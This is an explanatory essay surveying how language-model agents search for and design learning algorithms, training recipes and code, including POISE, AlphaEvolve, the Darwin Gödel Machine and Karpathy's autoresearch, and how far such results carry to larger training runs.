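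POISE shows why a search should keep candidates that look weak. In 11 of 21 rounds, the highest-scoring parent was not the one with the strongest later descendant. The winner descended from a variant that scored 44.2, well below GRPO, and a search that kept only the current leader would have discarded that variant.

A person can also steer such a search in plain language. When Xia and colleagues asked for rules that shorten answers without losing accuracy, four of ten new variants gave shorter answers and a higher overall score than GRPO. The best variant cut the average length by 29 per cent. It rewards brevity mainly on questions the model usually gets right, so the model can still reason at length about hard ones.

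A language model can also tune GRPO during training. *LLMZero* (2026) describes an agent that examines the model being trained at each checkpoint and changes several settings at once. It beat a grid search by a relative 6 to 15 per cent on four tasks. In the schedules it found, the permitted answer length and the number of answers per question kept growing, while the learning rate and the penalty for drifting from the reference model mostly rose and fell. The method is close to population-based training, but the agent bases its changes on a diagnosis instead of making them at random.

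Neither result provides much evidence about large models. Xia and colleagues leave tests at other scales to future work, and ScaleRL found that training recipes level off at different levels of performance, so a rule chosen after short runs may not be the best one for long runs.

### Forbidding the usual answers

Language models trained on text about GRPO, PPO and DQN tend to suggest similar algorithms. Sygkounas and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning standard components of reinforcement learning, including temporal-difference errors and separate networks for policy and value. Candidate algorithms could change the loss and add networks, but the policy network and the optimiser stayed fixed.

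Each candidate trained on five small control tasks with five random starts per task, for a total of 25 runs. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 processors, so a ten-generation search used around 1,200 processor-hours. Searches in which GPT-5.2 proposed the candidates ended with fitness between 0.65 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those with Claude 4.5 Opus ended between 0.37 and 0.47.

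One of the two best rules learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the policy to imitate the plans. The table compares this rule with hand-written methods by average reward.

| Task | Used in the search | PPO | Best other hand-written method | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Yes | −128 | −134 | −106 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −64 | −62 | −91 |
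| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 |
| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 88 | 248 |

The comparison uses the best point in each training run, which favors the evolved rule because its performance often fell afterwards. Its settings were also tuned after the search. Even so, it works without the field's most common parts, and it is far ahead on Swimmer. Adding back one forbidden part, an estimate of future value, lowered its best scores but made runs more consistent.

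The ban did not remove other methods from what the language model had learned. DreamerV3, for example, also learns a world model and uses it to improve a policy. Sygkounas and colleagues call their discoveries recombinations of existing mechanisms. Most human papers, including the first one on DQN, also recombine existing mechanisms, so this counts against the result only if the forecast was that search would find something unlike human-designed methods.

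### Faster code and better agents

Some language-model searches improve AI development without changing a learning rule. AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2025, extends FunSearch from single functions to whole programs. Google used it to rewrite a kernel (a low-level routine) that multiplies matrices during the training of its Gemini models. DeepMind reported that the new kernel was 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had accounted for roughly a twentieth of training time.

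A one per cent saving on a run of 86 million processor-hours, the estimate used earlier for GPT-4.5, would be 860,000 hours. The gain also avoids the transfer problem that makes laboratories wary of wide searches. A faster kernel returns the same matrix products as the old one, so the loss curve should not change, and engineers can time it at full size in seconds without training a model. AlphaEvolve therefore sped up Google's training without changing the human-designed learning algorithm. The figures for AlphaEvolve are Google's own.

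The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, comes from a group that includes Clune. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change would improve it. Such proofs can't be obtained in practice, so the newer system relies on tests. It is a coding agent, which is a language model combined with code that lets it open files and run commands. The agent edits that code. Each new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and an archive keeps older versions as possible parents, much as POISE's does. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

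The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model's parameters frozen. It made improvements such as adding better file-editing tools and trying several solutions, so it didn't search over learning rules. It did automate the search for a better searcher, which is closer to Clune's idea of AI-generating algorithms. But Clune proposed starting from a few simple ingredients, and the Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a language model that already contains much of what people have written about programming.

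### Autoresearch

In 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a very small version of the loop that can run on one good processor. As *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes it, a coding agent edits a single file containing the whole training program of a small language model. The model trains for five minutes and is then scored on how well it predicts unseen text, measured in bits per byte, where lower is better. The agent keeps or discards the change, records the outcome and tries again. It can run overnight unsupervised.

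The file contains the architecture, the optimiser and the schedule, so the agent can make changes at any of the search levels in the table at the start. In practice, much of its work is tuning. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that Karpathy's reported search found two architectural changes in addition to routine changes to settings.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the target was partly responsible for this, because only certain ideas help to lower loss in a fixed time. They kept Karpathy's set-up but extended each run to ten minutes and defined nine targets, such as the fewest parameters or the least memory, subject to a minimum quality. They gave each of six kinds of agent system 100 experiments per target, and gave the same number to a conventional tuner that could change only a fixed list of hyperparameters. The results below are for agents that used Anthropic's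 Claude Opus 5. Sequential Search, the simplest agent system, improves one program, one change at a time.

| Target (lower is better) | Starting program | Tuner | Sequential Search | Best of six agent systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, millions | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Training FLOPs per token, millions | 239 | 100 | 57 | 52 |
| Peak training memory, GiB | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
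| Seconds to reach the required quality | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |

This comparison is the most direct evidence so far of what a language model adds beyond hyperparameter tuning with the same number of trials. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the tuner achieved 54 per cent of Sequential Search's reduction in parameters, 60 per cent in FLOPs and 46 per cent in memory, but only 15 per cent in training time. Hyperparameters alone therefore explain about half of the gain on the first three targets, and the rest of that gain needed changes that were not on the tuner's list.

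A hundred runs of ten minutes each take about 17 processor-hours. Zoph and Le's first architecture search took at least 16,800 processor-days, although it used slower processors and worked on a different task.

Many of the changes resemble published ideas. To save parameters, for example, agents stored one layer instead of eight and applied it eight times, with separate learned scaling factors for each pass so that it could behave differently at different depths. Chen and colleagues point to a recent paper on nearly the same combination. They count 32 findings, 20 of which the searches accepted as improvements. They say that the details often differ from earlier work, but they don't claim scientific novelty.

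More elaborate agent systems did not reliably do better than Sequential Search, which came second overall with both language models that Chen and colleagues tried. AutoScientists, which coordinates a team of agents, came first with Claude Opus 5 but fifth of six with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GEAR, an evolutionary system, came first with GPT-6 Astra but fourth with Claude Opus 5. Whether the added complexity helps therefore seems to depend on the language model. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) warns that purpose-built research systems make it hard to separate the system's contribution from the agent's own ability.

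Language models also have weaknesses that random mutation lacks. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that as an agent's record of past attempts grows, its proposals become more conservative, and progress stalls long before the budget runs out. The remedy is to start a new agent with the best program so far but no record of the failures. *Large Discovery Models* instead adds a statistical model that predicts which programs are worth testing, using the same expected-improvement rule that tuned AlphaGo. If progress stalls, the language model can add new dimensions to the statistical model, which AlphaGo's tuner could not do.

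### From ten minutes to an hour

Chen and colleagues trained six winning programs from scratch for an hour, without further changes. At first the programs kept their lead over the starting program. One that the search had selected for using little text reached 0.959 bits per byte after 30 minutes, with 43 per cent less text than the starting program needed. But by the end of the hour all six had fallen behind, scoring between 0.937 and 0.977 against the starting program's 0.930.

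Part of the explanation is that the search had fitted the learning-rate schedules to short runs. One program's learning rate had reached zero after about 24 minutes, and another's had fallen to 2 per cent of its peak after about 27. A person could quickly lengthen the schedules, so the test is a little unfair to the other changes in those programs. But it shows that someone has to know which parts of a result depend on the scale of the search.

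In a second, more successful experiment, the researchers gave an agent a library of the ideas found so far and asked it to lower the loss in hour-long runs. The resulting model had the same number of parameters as the starting program and reached 0.911 bits per byte, compared with 0.930. The ideas could therefore be reused, but only after a new search at the new scale had selected and adapted them.

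An hour is still a very short training run. The starting program performs around 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in that time, about a billionth of the largest training run assumed in the discussion of the evolution anchor. After more work, these searches found gains that persisted when training time increased sixfold, but they do not show which gains would persist through a further billionfold increase in compute.

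### Research agents in laboratories

AI laboratories can test ideas at larger scales than academic groups can, and some have published figures on how much of this work AI now does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to rate the work.

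The share of the work that Claude leads does not measure its share of the progress. If that 26 per cent took no time and the rest went on as before, research would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to do half of the work. The 26 per cent figure is therefore consistent with Anthropic's report that it found no sustained twofold acceleration. The calculation is crude because it leaves out Claude's help with work it doesn't lead, which would raise the speed-up, and the possibility that work Claude leads takes longer or produces less, which would lower it.

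An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents did all the engineering, but in both case studies the researchers who had written the original paper rejected the result. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. Two cases are a very small sample, and the researchers may have judged the agents against their own way of answering the question.

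In autoresearch, an agent can try a hundred changes and use a numerical score to tell which are improvements, whereas in open-ended research someone has to decide what would count as an answer. *Athanor* (2026), a system for agents that improve models after their initial training, is based on the view that as agents become more intelligent, the bottleneck moves from having plausible ideas to running and verifying experiments. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could run the experiments, so the difficulty in those cases seems to have been judgement.

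### Search or design?

All these systems are outer-loop search in the sense that an automated process proposes a learning algorithm, trains a model with it, and keeps or discards it according to a score. In *Automating AI Research*, a thesis on meta-learning, Kirsch (2025) accordingly presents language models that run experiments as an extension of earlier attempts to have machines discover learning algorithms.

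There is also a good case for calling it design. The proposer reasons about why the last attempt failed, as Byrnes said programmers would do instead of waiting for an automated search. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes an agent that traced a small language model's slow training to the software that computes attention. The proposer's knowledge comes from human work, and people can read the result. Every variant that POISE produced is recognisably related to GRPO.

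The three measures of what drives progress give different answers. The easiest is compute. If a search consists of a hundred ten-minute trials and is followed by one hour-long run, the trials use 94 per cent of the computation. But human researchers also use most of their compute for experiments, so a high percentage doesn't distinguish a search from a research group.

Search also accounts for more of the gain, at least within a single experiment. Nobody edited the programs between the first trial and the last, so the improvement depended on the loop, though it might also have depended on the human starting point. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* suggests that its language model did well on simple optimisers partly because the model's training text covers them thoroughly.

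Information is the hardest to assign, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) provide unusually good evidence about it in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. They had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets and restricted what the agents could learn from the validation data used to score each attempt. In one version, the agent was told only whether its latest model had beaten its previous best, and it did as well as or better than when it saw the full score. If an agent submits 50 models and seven of them set a new record, including the first, which always does, there are (49 choose 6) ≈ 14 million possible sequences of answers. The agent can therefore have learned at most log₂(14 million) ≈ 24 bits from the scores.

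The agent could also learn from its own training runs, so 24 bits is not a limit on how much it learned. But 24 bits is within the range Byrnes gave in 2021 for search, a few dozen to a few hundred bits.

Bertran and colleagues also measured how short a description of the finished recipe could be. One agent had built a small language model with about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. A second agent, which saw neither the code nor the scores, matched the model's performance using a 16-token note. An 8-token note had no room for details such as the batch size, and performance dropped sharply. At about 17 bits per token, 16 tokens hold at most 270 bits, fewer than the Evolved Transformer's 385.

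Such a short note is enough only because the reader already knows terms like "Muon". The same recipe would take many thousands of bits if written as code for a machine without that knowledge. Those bits come from the literature, so by this measure people supplied almost everything, perhaps even more than in the searches of 2019, when a machine had to arrange the parts without drawing on the literature.

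But an agent can also deserve credit for a new algorithm if it chose which of the thousands of published ideas to try, in what form and in what order, and then wrote the code. If it rewrites 100 lines at ten bits a line, it has made 1,000 bits of choices that a human researcher would otherwise have made. We credit a person who combines ideas from other people's papers with the new algorithm, so it would be inconsistent to credit the literature instead when a machine does the combining.

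The better count depends on what we want to know. People should get the credit if we want to know where the ideas came from, but a laboratory working out how many researchers it needs should credit the machine, since it no longer has to pay anyone to make the choices the machine now makes.

Few of these results pass the test for extreme outer-loop search. Even if the search did most of the design work, people knew in advance roughly how a variant of GRPO or a small Transformer would learn. The rule that Sygkounas and colleagues found without the usual ingredients comes closest, because nobody had directed the search to use planning. Even so, researchers could read the program and describe it in a sentence.

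Both sides of the older dispute have therefore been partly right. Clune expected the outer loop to become automatic and to reach beyond hyperparameters, and it has done both, though mostly on small models. Byrnes expected that a mind would still work out learning algorithms from general principles, and that people would be able to read them, and so far this has held. He did not expect that the designer might be a program, and his argument about learning from failed runs now applies to language models as well as people.

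Algorithms written by language models have only part of the safety advantage that Byrnes saw in human design. People can read the code, but the advantage depends on somebody taking the time to check it, because an overnight run can produce a hundred changes and the explanation attached to a change may be wrong, as it was for analytic-variance scaling.

Much of the disagreement is about how far a language model can go beyond its training data when it proposes algorithms, and no experiment described here isolates that. Banning familiar methods is a weak test, because the model can still use any method from its training data that the ban leaves out. A stronger test would train a language model only on text from before 2017, give it a translation task and a budget for experiments, and check whether it produced something like the Transformer.
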